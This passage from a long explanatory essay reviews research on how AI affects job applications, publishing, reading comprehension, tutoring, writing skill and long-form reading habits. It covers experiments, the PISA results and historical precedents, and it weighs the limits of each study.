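Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which proposals gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Real proposals kept more than half of their value to employers, so the actual effect on hiring was probably smaller.

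In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied how employers responded, using web-programming and internet-marketing jobs on the same site over eight months of 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent after the tool appeared, and it fell more among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' past record instead, and the link between replies and the site's reputation score rose by 22 percent. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many people employers hired or how often workers completed the job.

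Employers kept reading applications, though they trusted the words less. Galdin and Silbert used clicks and scrolling to estimate how many applications each employer seriously considered. The number received per job rose from 29 to 63, while the number considered rose from about 12 to about 17, a smaller share of the total.

Proposals are about 100 words long, and people don't read them for pleasure. A novel or a good essay is worth reading whether or not it proves anything about its author, so losing that signal should matter less there. The employers' response may carry over more easily, since readers who distrust unfamiliar prose can also rely on a writer's record. That would hurt new writers most, because they have no record yet.

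### Sorting a surplus

The usual reply to Kirschenbaum is that people have had too much to read for centuries. Karin Wulf, who interviewed him for The Scholarly Kitchen, recalled earlier fears that cheap print would ruin the economy by distracting workers. In *Too Much to Know* (2010), the historian Ann Blair describes how scholars in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries complained of too many books and learned to manage them with indexes, bibliographies and collections of extracts. One of them, the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner, published a catalogue of about 10,000 works in 1545 to help.

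Heckman (2023), in *Thoughts on the Textpocalypse*, distrusts comparisons of this kind because people make them after adapting to the older media, which makes the outcome look more inevitable than it was. Publishing costs also differ. A sixteenth-century printer had to pay for paper and labour before selling any copies, so it made sense to turn down a hopeless manuscript. Listing an e-book on Amazon costs almost nothing, and most of the sorting happens after publication.

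The volume of machine-written text can also overwhelm the people who choose what to publish. Kirschenbaum described a science-fiction magazine whose editor had to close submissions in early 2023 because so many automated stories were arriving. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Hachette, a larger publisher, cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated, which Hachette's own checks had missed.

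Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle* calls on editors to refuse AI text, and on teachers and critics to learn to recognize it, though it admits that this will get harder as the models improve. Editors don't have to catch everything, since in the invented example their selection is worth reading as long as more than a third of it is good. But closing submissions also shuts out unknown writers, and a reader who sticks to familiar names won't find out which new ones were worth the 20 minutes.

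## What happens to understanding when AI summarises a text?

People who ask a chatbot questions while reading a text usually understand the text at least as well as people who only read it. People who take the chatbot's answer instead of looking at the sources tend to learn less. The reading experiments used texts of a few pages at most, so they are weak evidence about books.

### Why a summary could help or harm

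Reading a summary instead of the full text means losing detail, but that doesn't always matter. In 1980 Lynne Reder and John Anderson found that students who studied summaries a fifth as long as a textbook chapter remembered the main points better than students who read the chapter, even months later. A good summary may therefore be better for someone who only wants the main points. But it leaves out most of the evidence, so the reader can't judge whether the author's argument is sound. Summary readers also miss the practice of following a long text.

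Readers also have to trust the summary. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025) checked almost 5,000 chatbot summaries of scientific papers and articles. The odds that a summary stated a finding too broadly were nearly five times as high for chatbots as for human experts. Newer models may do better, but a reader who never opens the paper can't tell whether the summary overstates its findings.

A summary can also prepare someone to read the full text. In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read people a vague passage about arranging things into groups and not doing too many at once. Those who heard beforehand that it was about washing clothes recalled about twice as many of its ideas as those who heard no topic. Hearing the topic afterwards made no difference. Reading a summary first could help in the same way, because the reader would know what each sentence refers to. It could also lead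 the reader to skip the full text.

Reading a summary after the text can correct a misreading, but it may replace trying to remember what the text said. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down what they could recall. Five minutes later, the students who had reread it remembered more (81 percent against 75). A week later, they remembered less (42 percent against 56). Reading a chatbot's summary is closer to rereading than to recall, so an experiment that tests people straight away may make the summary look more useful than it is.

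Asking a chatbot questions while reading differs from reading a summary because the reader still has the full text in front of them. The chatbot can explain an unfamiliar word or event when the reader gets stuck on it. The risk is cognitive offloading, since a reader who asks for the main idea of every paragraph never has to work one out.

### Answers in place of sources

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared chatbots with web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (abstract in Digital Scholarship, *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025). In a typical experiment, people learned about a practical topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. The chatbot users put less effort into their advice, which was shorter and more generic (Melumad, *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than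 using Google search*, 2025). They also felt they had learned less.

The gap persisted when both groups had the same core facts, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Melumad and Yun think people learn more when they have to find and combine sources themselves. Adding web links to the chatbot's answers did not help much, because people who already had a summary saw little reason to follow them. In another experiment, 1,501 people judged the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found chatbot users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, as infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus journal article AI produces shallower knowledge than web search* (2025) reports.

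PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that the participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, so they may have questioned the chatbot less than someone with a real garden would. The comparison is also more informative about browsing than about long-form reading, because the web searchers looked through several pages of gardening tips and nobody read a book on the subject.

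Outside the laboratory, people rarely open a source after reading an AI search summary. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, and in 15 percent when it did not. When a summary appeared, they clicked on a source it cited in 1 percent of visits.

This comparison can't show how many clicks the summaries prevented. Google showed them more often for long searches phrased as questions, and the people asking may have wanted only a short answer. Google's summaries have also changed since March 2025. But even without a summary, people didn't click on any ordinary result in 85 percent of visits, so most sources were already going unread.

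### Long reading or skimming?

The harm from a summary depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Jakob Nielsen, a web design specialist, estimated in 2008 that people had time to read at most 28 percent of the words on an average web page they visited. Someone who reads an accurate summary instead of skimming in this way may lose very little.

Some students skipped assigned reading long before AI could summarise it. Colin Burchfield and John Sappington (2000) used surprise quizzes to estimate how many psychology students had done the reading, and found that the share fell from about 80 percent in 1981 to about 20 percent in 1997. An AI summary leaves students better informed if they would otherwise have skipped the chapter, but those who would have read it lose the evidence, the examples and the practice if they read the summary instead.

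Experiments can't show which kind of student is more common, because researchers decide who gets the chatbot. The share of Americans who read for pleasure has held steady since 2023, which suggests that summaries have not yet displaced much leisure reading. But that figure leaves out the things people have to read, such as reports and set texts, and those are mostly what they want summarised.

### Studying with the text on the screen

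The best-known school experiment compared using a chatbot with taking notes. In *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues analysed results from 344 students aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools in 2024. The students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each of two history passages, one about apartheid and one about the Cuban Missile Crisis. Each student studied one passage with a chatbot that could define words, explain ideas and summarise. For the other passage, about half only took notes, while the rest took notes and used the chatbot.

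Three days later, the students took a surprise test. On questions that required them to connect different parts of a passage or infer something it did not state, the note-takers scored 4.9 out of 12 after taking notes and 4.0 after using the chatbot, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations. On questions about facts stated in the text, notes had an advantage of 0.44 standard deviations. Combining notes with the chatbot was only slightly better than using the chatbot alone, by about 0.14 standard deviations on both kinds of question.

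Students who had tried notes and the chatbot separately rated the chatbot as more helpful for learning the text, although they learned less with it. Of these students, 42 percent preferred the chatbot and 27 percent preferred notes. If students choose methods by how helpful they feel, many will choose the less effective one.

The experiment had no group that simply read the passages, so it can't show that the chatbot did harm. Using the chatbot may have been better than reading alone but worse than taking notes. The students were also more used to taking notes than to using a chatbot, and the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, a model already dated in 2024. The passages were about 385 words each, shorter than many newspaper articles.

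*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in Berlin in which 334 university students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. A control group had only the text, while the others also had a chatbot that answered questions from the course material. On a test immediately afterwards, students with access to the chatbot scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than the control group.

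In a study by Fischer and colleagues, students who had a chatbot throughout showed the clearest gain, at 0.34 of a standard deviation. The researchers had expected students to do best if they read alone for ten minutes before getting access. Those students gained 0.13, which could have been chance. They sent a burst of questions as soon as the chatbot became available, whereas the others started using it gradually as they read. The difference between the two groups' gains was of only borderline statistical significance, so it is weak evidence for a rule about when to start using AI.

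Students in the Berlin experiment could not take notes or highlight the text, so the chatbot was compared with reading alone. This may explain why the result looks so different from that of the English experiment. Students might learn most from taking notes, less from a chatbot and least from reading alone, but this order is only a guess because the two experiments used different texts, students and delays.

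### What students remember later

Some of the benefit can last at least a week. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont an introductory text of about 1,300 words and up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool, and the others could use the web and the library but no AI.

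Students with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others on a short test immediately afterwards, which all students took without AI. A week later, about three-quarters of their lead in percentage points remained. Only about two-thirds of the students with access used it, so the effect on actual users was probably larger.

The students with AI access spent 12 percent less time on writing and 10 percent more on reading and searching for information. In the chat logs, 57 percent of them asked for explanations and 17 percent asked for summaries of readings. But they worked in a supervised room and could not leave if they finished early. At home, a student who saves time on an essay can spend it on something else.

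A Brazilian trial with a much longer delay found the opposite. In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates who were learning about AI to study with ChatGPT or with traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the other group averaged 6.85, according to ScienceAlert's *Study finds ChatGPT may help you learn faster but there's a catch*.

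| Experiment | What students did without AI | Delay before the test | Difference with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Took notes | 3 days | −0.38 SD in comprehension |
| Fischer and colleagues | Read, without notes | None | +0.23 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Read and searched the web | None | +0.27 SD |
| Barcaui | Used traditional study methods | 45 days | −1.1 points out of 10 |

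The length of the delay can't fully explain the disagreement, since most of the Middlebury gain remained after a week. But AI users may forget faster over a month or two. To find out, researchers would have to test students from a single experiment both immediately and several weeks later.

How students use the chatbot probably matters more. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 of a standard deviation. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the student. In one, high-school students with ordinary access to GPT-4 solved more maths problems during practice but scored 0.19 of a standard deviation lower on a later exam without it. Gains often came from systems that coached students.

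### AI tutors over a whole term

Studies that give students an AI tutor for a whole term are more realistic than half-hour laboratory tests. The most discouraging result comes from a University of Maryland study, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026), which covered 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in autumn 2025. Half the instructors, chosen at random, gave their classes a chatbot that drew on the course materials. Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, access to the chatbot lowered final grades by 0.37 of a standard deviation. Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 of a standard deviation.

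A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports a fall in grades of 0.29 across all courses, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It also found that nearly three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11.3 percent concerned practice or test preparation.

But few students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, quotes the researchers' figure that only about 15 percent of students with access ever tried it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. If the whole effect came from these users, they would have had to lose an average of about 1.9 standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That would move an average student to about the bottom 3 percent of the class, which is hard to believe when many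 of them used the tutor only once.

Bartanen concludes that the main claims are unsupported or wrong. Access to the tutor could have affected students who never used it, perhaps because their instructors taught differently or because an official chatbot encouraged them to use other chatbots. Chance differences between the two groups of instructors could also have affected the result, since random assignment is much less likely to produce similar groups with 30 people than with 2,379. The result is a reason not to assume that offering a chatbot will help, but it is poor evidence that using one lowers grades.

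*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain in a larger trial, which followed 7,200 students in subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including practice tutors, role-play exercises and chatbots that asked questions before giving answers, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools first. Scores in exams without AI, mostly supervised and on paper, rose by 0.32 of a standard deviation. The plausible range is 0.06 to 0.59, so the gain could be quite small.

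Li and colleagues credit the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. In Maryland, by contrast, only two instructors had the chatbot set at the end of term to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it. That difference in design may well matter, but it is hard to test by comparing the two trials because use was low in Maryland.

AI tutoring can match human tutoring for some purposes. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that both kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains. But preparing for an exam is a narrower task than following a long book, and much of the material in the trials at the 19 universities was mathematical.

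### Summaries and science scores in PISA

According to the OECD's PISA test of 15-year-olds, 46 percent of students across the OECD used chatbots at least weekly to help them learn in 2025. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that about one in five used AI for schoolwork almost daily. Students who used it for particular tasks, such as summarising texts, researching a topic or drafting, scored about 20 points (around a year of schooling) lower in science than those who did not.

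Such a gap could appear even if summaries had no effect. Suppose half of all students are strong readers who average 510 points in science, and half are weak readers who average 450. If a third of the strong readers and two-thirds of the weak ones use AI summaries, the users will average 470 and the non-users 490. The 20-point gap would arise only because weak readers are more likely to use the summaries.

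Differences in social background don't seem to explain the whole gap in test scores between students who use AI and those who don't. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) reports that students who used AI for drafting still scored lower after the OECD adjusted for social background, and that summarising assigned reading showed a similar pattern. But that adjustment doesn't account for how well students could read before they began using AI. Non-users were also more likely to say that they sought help when they needed it, according to Education International's *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), and that habit could raise their scores by itself.

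The OECD has warned that these results don't prove causation, according to El Mostrador's *Conclusiones PISA 2025* (2026). Schleicher's foreword to the OECD report nevertheless gives a causal explanation, that students learn through "productive cognitive struggle" and AI harms them when it removes the struggle. The note-taking experiment supports this explanation better than the PISA gap does. Students who used AI weekly for general purposes scored about the same as non-users, which suggests that any harm depends on what students use AI for.

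### The case for AI as a reading aid

The best case for AI is that it can help people keep reading a text they would otherwise give up on. A dictionary seldom helped the Kansas students who struggled with *Bleak House*. A chatbot can explain what a word means in a particular sentence, or what a Lord Chancellor does and why Dickens places one in the fog, and it can answer follow-up questions. Many of the English schoolchildren in the note-taking experiment valued their chatbot because it made difficult material easier to approach.

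It is less clear who would benefit most. In Berlin, the gains were concentrated among students who had done poorly on an earlier test and among those who said they were less prone to procrastination and distraction. At Middlebury, students with better grades and admissions scores tended to gain more. A chatbot may help weaker readers who have the discipline to keep working, but those without that discipline may be most tempted to ask for a summary and stop.

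Teaching could help. The OECD found that among frequent users in PISA, students who used AI to help them learn and whose schools had taught them to judge the quality of its output tended to do better than those without such guidance. This is also a correlation, and schools that teach students to check AI output may be better in other respects. The OECD also found that better-off students were more likely to get such lessons. The trial at 19 universities is stronger evidence that teachers can make AI useful, although it tested whole sets of tools, so it's unclear which ones worked.

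For long-form reading, the most useful experiment would give people a whole book and several weeks to finish it. A chatbot might remind them of an assumption from chapter two when it became important in chapter nine, helping them follow an argument they would otherwise have lost. With those reminders available, they might also stop trying to remember earlier chapters. Testing them without the chatbot, weeks after they finished, would help to show which had happened.

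## What is lost when AI does the writing?

People who let AI write for them usually produce better work than they would alone, but they remember less of it and sometimes learn less from it. The losses are clearest when AI does the part of a task that people needed to practise. No study has yet followed writers long enough to show whether they lose the ability to reason or write for themselves.

### Is writing a kind of thinking?

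Teachers and essayists often object to AI prose on the grounds that writing is thinking, and Paul Graham's forecast about "write-nots" depends on the same idea. The idea has some basis in how people write. Dolven points out that writers spend more than half their time pausing, and much of that time rereading what they have just written. As they reread, they may notice a missing step, change the sentence and end up with a different view. This description fits an essayist working out an argument better than someone filling in an incident report.

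In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie (2026), an economist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, replaces the slogan that writing is thinking with three questions: whether AI improves the text, whether producing prose builds the writer's later ability to reason and judge, and whether the form of prose changes what readers believe and remember. The answers can differ. For example, a student who uses AI may hand in a better essay but be worse at judging arguments a year later.

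He also divides writing into tasks, including putting a known claim into grammatical English, making a vague idea explicit enough to examine, and deciding what the evidence supports. He thinks people can often delegate the grammar safely, but that it's risky to delegate the first attempt to put a problem into words. His example is a historian with a document that the usual explanation can't account for. If she asks a chatbot for a draft, she will probably get a clear version of the usual explanation and spend her time improving it. If she writes her own rough account first, she has to deal with the document, and the chatbot can tidy the prose afterwards.

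The economist Deirdre McCloskey had already rejected this kind of division in 1985. She argued that writers discover the details of an argument, and often its flaws, only by writing it out. Fourie accepts that, and concedes that his division works best for routine passages, such as the description of a standard method, and worst for original arguments. So anyone who delegates the wording of an original argument is probably delegating some of the thinking too. (Fourie used AI to help draft and revise his own paper, which he discloses.)

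### The text and its readers

AI does improve many ordinary kinds of writing. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and reports. Those with ChatGPT finished about 40 percent faster, and evaluators gave their work higher marks. The weakest writers gained the most.

Faster drafting could also improve arguments, because a writer can try more versions. Fourie imagines a writer with 40 hours who needs seven hours to write each version and one hour to check it against the evidence. She can try five versions (40 ÷ 8). If AI cuts the writing to one hour, she can try 20 (40 ÷ 2). But even if drafting took no time, she could check only 40, and the extra versions are useless if she can't tell which is best.

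Writing with AI may also shift a writer's judgement. Fourie cites an experiment by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) with 2,582 people, in which a writing assistant suggested phrases that favoured one side of a public issue. People who saw the suggestions ended up about 0.4 points closer to that side, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Most of them thought the suggestions were balanced, and warning them made no measurable difference. The same arguments had less effect as plain text, so writing with the assistant seems to have contributed to the shift.

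The form of prose also affects readers. Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann (2024) found that a statistic lost about 73 percent of its effect on people's beliefs within a day, while a story lost 32 percent. In another study that Fourie describes, people who heard spoken explanations of financial choices were more likely to copy an answer if the explanation was richly worded, even when the arguments were about equally good. That habit becomes riskier when AI can word a wrong answer just as richly, unless readers learn to discount rich wording, as employers did with cover letters.

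### What writing teaches the writer

There was good evidence that writing helps people learn long before chatbots. Steve Graham, Sharlene Kiuhara and Meade MacKay (2020) combined 56 school experiments in which pupils wrote about science, social studies or maths. Writing improved their learning by about 0.30 of a standard deviation on average, enough to move a typical pupil from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile. The results varied widely between experiments.

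Part of the reason may be that people remember what they produce better than what they read. Sharon Bertsch and colleagues (2007) found an average advantage of about 0.40 standard deviations across 86 studies. But most of those studies tested memory for simple material, such as single words, and the advantage shrank as the material became more complex.

These results suggest that a pupil who gets AI to write an essay on photosynthesis will learn less about photosynthesis than one who writes it. They don't show that writing makes people better at judging unrelated questions, or that pupils have to write every sentence themselves. The experiments also can't separate the benefit of composing from the benefits of revising, checking facts or getting comments from a teacher.

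### The MIT brain-recording study

The best-known study of AI and writing is much smaller. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people from universities around Boston into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, one could use a search engine without AI answers, and one had no tools. In each of three sessions, everyone had 20 minutes to answer a question from a college entrance test, such as whether people should always think before they speak.

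The participants wore caps that recorded electrical activity in the brain, and the researchers measured connectivity, or how closely activity in different regions was linked. Connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays. After the first session, 15 of the 18 could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, compared with 2 of the 18 in each of the other groups.

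In a fourth session, 18 of the participants returned to a topic they had already written about, but under different conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and their brain connectivity was lower than that of people who had worked without tools from the start. The researchers suggested that relying on AI builds up a "cognitive debt".

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that the study was too small to support this. They calculate that it needed about 159 people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Although that is stricter than the usual 80 percent, some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group. They also found that the original paper gives opposite accounts of which group quoted better in the fourth session, and doesn't explain clearly how the researchers corrected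 for running up to 1,000 statistical tests.

The brain recordings are hard to interpret even if the differences are real. The study counted links that were stronger in one group than in another, so a low count doesn't mean a brain was doing little. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna said that high connectivity can be a sign of deep engagement, but also of inefficient thinking or overload. She also stressed that the study could not show the long-term effects of habitual use.

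The quoting result is easier to believe, but it's not very surprising that people can't recite sentences they didn't write. Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting one sentence shows much about learning. They also note that people who used a search engine quoted just as well as people who used no tools, so outside help in itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

One result from the fourth session fits Fourie's advice to write a rough account first. People who had begun without tools showed higher connectivity when they switched to ChatGPT. But this is only a hint because so few people took part, and they were also working on a familiar topic.

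### Tests after the AI is gone

Researchers learn more by taking AI away and testing what people can still do. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 people this way after they completed a programming task. Those with AI averaged 89 percent on the task, compared with 69 percent for those without it. On a quiz about their own code straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41 percent and the others 53 percent. The gap was almost the same two days later, so the AI users had taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster.

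In the high-school maths trial, ordinary access to GPT-4 similarly raised students' practice scores, by 48 percent, but led to a later loss. A version that gave hints and withheld answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and avoided most of that loss. The Star also mentions a study of 27,000 Chinese students, published in June 2026, in which AI shortened homework and raised homework marks but led to significantly worse exam results.

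In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people 15 fraction problems. About half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), people who had used AI in this and two related experiments, which covered maths and reading, did worse without it and were less persistent. This could happen even if AI didn't take away any skill. The control group had just practised fractions by solving 15 problems themselves, and losing a helpful tool without warning may have annoyed the AI users enough to make them give up.

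None of these tasks is much like writing an essay. The closest study is the Middlebury experiment by Contractor and Reyes, in which students who could use AI while writing an essay did better when tested without it, both immediately and a week later. Most of them had asked the chatbot for explanations. This fits the maths trial, where the harm came from a chatbot that would do students' exercises for them.

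Even the studies that found losses tested people within minutes, days or weeks. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that such results don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill. It also describes a medical study that comes closer to showing one. After several hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent. Doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so other changes in patients or workload could also have contributed to the drop.

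### The British survey and PISA

In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. He thinks cognitive offloading explains the link, since people who hand more of their thinking to tools practise it less. According to PsyPost's *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (2025), the scores combined performance tests with self-assessments, and Gerlich also interviewed 50 participants.

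The survey can't show whether heavier AI use came before lower scores. People who find hard thinking unpleasant may be quicker to use a chatbot. Younger participants used AI more and scored lower, but they also differ from older people in experience and education. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (Georgiou, 2025) reports a small experiment that avoids this problem by assigning people at random. People who wrote an argument with ChatGPT felt less mentally engaged than people who wrote without it, but the result relies on self-reports and covers a single task.

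PISA has far more data but also can't establish causation. Students who never or almost never used AI to draft assignments averaged 509 points in science, according to The Star, while those who did so almost every day averaged 481. The 28-point gap equals about 1.4 years of schooling at the OECD's usual conversion rate, and it remains after adjusting for social background. Drafting with AI is common. In Viet Nam, 52 percent of students do it at least once a week.

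As with AI summaries, weaker students may be more likely to ask for help. Schleicher acknowledges this and reports that the pattern reverses in some places. Students who drafted with AI at least weekly scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao. If drafting with AI did about the same damage everywhere, the gap should not change direction. Differences in who uses AI and what teachers ask them to do with it probably explain a good part of the gap. The scores are also for science, so they don't show whether these students had become worse writers.

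### Who gains from delegating

The case for delegating writing to AI is strongest for people who find writing much harder than having something to say. Fourie imagines a researcher who reads English fluently but needs three hours to write a page that a native speaker could write in one hour. Tatsuya Amano and colleagues (2023) found that this difficulty affects whose work gets published. Among researchers with a single paper in English, native speakers seldom blamed a rejection on their English. The rate was roughly 2.5 times as high among researchers from countries with moderate or low English proficiency.

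Chatbots seem to be reducing this disadvantage. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) used word patterns to detect AI help in about two million research papers posted online. Researchers who started using AI then posted between 36 and 60 percent more papers a month, depending on the website. Among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, the increase reached about 89 percent on two of the sites. These figures are probably too high, because someone who posts many papers in a month is more likely to have one flagged that month. Some AI detectors also mistake the prose of second-language writers for machine text. An increase in the number of papers also doesn't show that their quality improved.

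Readers can benefit as well. In hiring and investment experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues (2026), giving applicants ChatGPT generally made it harder for evaluators to pick the strongest, but made it easier when applicants came from non-English-speaking countries, because poor English had been hiding good candidates.

For some disabled writers, the physical work of writing is the obstacle. Shanqing Cai and colleagues (2024) tested a system in which a language model expands abbreviations, such as the first letter of each word, into sentences. Two people with motor neurone disease, who typed by moving their eyes, wrote 29 to 60 percent faster with it. Simpler tools can help students with learning disabilities. Amy Gillespie and Steve Graham (2014) found that dictating improved these students' writing by about 0.55 of a standard deviation.

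In these cases the writer still decides what to say, which is the part of writing that Fourie wants people to keep. Banning all AI assistance would burden these writers heavily and protect very little thinking. A harder case is a first-year student whose assignment is meant to teach the skill that a chatbot would replace. Fourie's rule of writing first and getting help afterwards may not suit complete beginners, since they often learn more from studying a worked example than from struggling alone.

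### A society that reads but does not write

In *A Perishable Ability?*, Cunha (2025), of the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil, thinks most people could stop composing text within the foreseeable future, leaving the skill to a few professionals, mainly creative writers. Everyone else would dictate or ask a machine to write for them. They could still have what he calls passive literacy, the ability to read but not write.

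His main precedent is Linear B, a script that palace officials in Mycenaean Greece used from about 1500 to 1200 BCE. More than 5,000 clay tablets survive, mostly accounts and other administrative records. When the palaces fell, people in the Aegean stopped writing until they adopted the alphabet centuries later.

The comparison is weak in several ways. Only a small group, perhaps several hundred tablet writers, ever used Linear B, whereas billions of people write today. The Mycenaeans also stopped writing because the palaces that needed records had gone, while people now want more text than ever and have found a cheaper way to produce it. And the Mycenaeans lost reading along with writing, so their case can't show what happens to people who still read but no longer write. It does show that a society can stop writing once its institutions no longer need it, so Cunha's prediction depends largely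 on what schools and employers continue to demand.

Sweden is a better precedent for a society where most people read but few write. A church law of 1686 required everyone to learn to read, and clergy visited households to test them. By the mid-eighteenth century most Swedes could read, but far fewer could write. These readers mostly knew a small number of religious texts very well, so their example is less helpful for judging whether people who never write could follow a long, unfamiliar argument.

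In *Does Writing have a Future?*, Gunkel rejects talk of the end of writing. He argues that AI threatens only the idea of writing in which an author's intention gives a text its meaning, and that readers have always made the meaning themselves. That may explain how a machine-written text can mean something, but it doesn't answer Cunha, because people could find plenty of meaning in texts they couldn't write.

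### From writing back to reading

There is decent evidence that writing helps children read. Steve Graham and Michael Hebert (2010) combined the results of school experiments and found that writing about a text improved pupils' understanding of it by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. Getting primary-school pupils to write more improved their reading comprehension by about 0.3. To summarise a chapter, a pupil has to decide which points matter and how they connect, and following the next chapter takes much the same thinking.

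Dolven suggests a further benefit, which is that people who read as writers think about other ways a sentence could have gone. Someone who has struggled to get from one step of an argument to the next may also be quicker to notice when an author has skipped a step. This is plausible, but researchers have not tested whether adults who stop writing lose this benefit, and plenty of people read difficult books without ever writing anything long.

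Most adults probably write few long texts after they leave school, so AI can't take much writing practice away from them. People who write reports for a living have more to lose, though they tend to have years of practice already. If AI writing weakens long-form reading, the effect should appear first among pupils, who are still learning to read and write at length and whose essays are among the easiest writing tasks to give a chatbot.

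## Is long reading becoming the habit of a minority class?

Reading many books is already a minority habit in the United States, and education distinguishes these readers more clearly than money does. But they are only loosely a class, because many Americans with little schooling also read a great deal, and among teenagers in rich countries, reading scores have recently fallen most in better-off families.

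### The reading class

In a 2005 review of research on reading, the sociologists Wendy Griswold, Terry McDonnell and Nathan Wright argued that mass book reading was a historical exception, lasting from about the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century in North America and north-western Europe. Before that, most habitual readers came from a small group with schooling and leisure. The sociologists thought reading was returning to this base, "a self-perpetuating minority that we shall call the reading class".

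Alan Jacobs, an English professor who quotes them, agrees about the exception but dates it later, between 1945 and about 2000. Perhaps 2 percent of Americans attended a university at the start of the twentieth century, compared with nearly 70 percent when he was writing. After the Second World War, the government paid for returning soldiers to go to college, and professors who had taught sonnets to 11 students at a time had to teach them to 40.

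The polls fit the sociologists' dates better. *Twilight of the Books* (Crain, 2007) cites Gallup surveys in which 29 percent of American adults were reading a book in 1937 but only 17 percent in 1955, when colleges were expanding and television was spreading. Jacobs describes what colleges expected of people, but a student can get through a poetry course without becoming a habitual reader.

If mass reading was an exception, it might have faded even without smartphones or chatbots, so its decline needs less explaining than most essays on post-literacy assume. Miller's Book Review's *Serious Reading Was Always a Minority Sport* makes a similar case against the current alarm. But "minority" is vague, since it could describe a society where 40 percent of people read books habitually or one where 4 percent do.

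### Harrington's luxury good

Mary Harrington expects wealth to determine who still reads at length. In an essay for The New York Times, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Thinking is a luxury good* (2025), she compares digital media to junk food. As processed snacks became cheaper and harder to resist, people with money and time found ways to stay healthy, and obesity became strongly linked to poverty. She fears that poor concentration will become linked to poverty in the same way. People have to learn to read at length, phones make that harder, and richer families can pay to keep phones away.

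Harrington's examples come from the very rich. Bill Gates and Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's parent company, have talked about limiting their children's screen time. Some parents make nannies sign "no phone" contracts. The Waldorf School of the Peninsula in California, which restricts devices, charges $34,000 a year for younger pupils. Harrington concedes that this is still a niche practice, so her argument is mostly a forecast.

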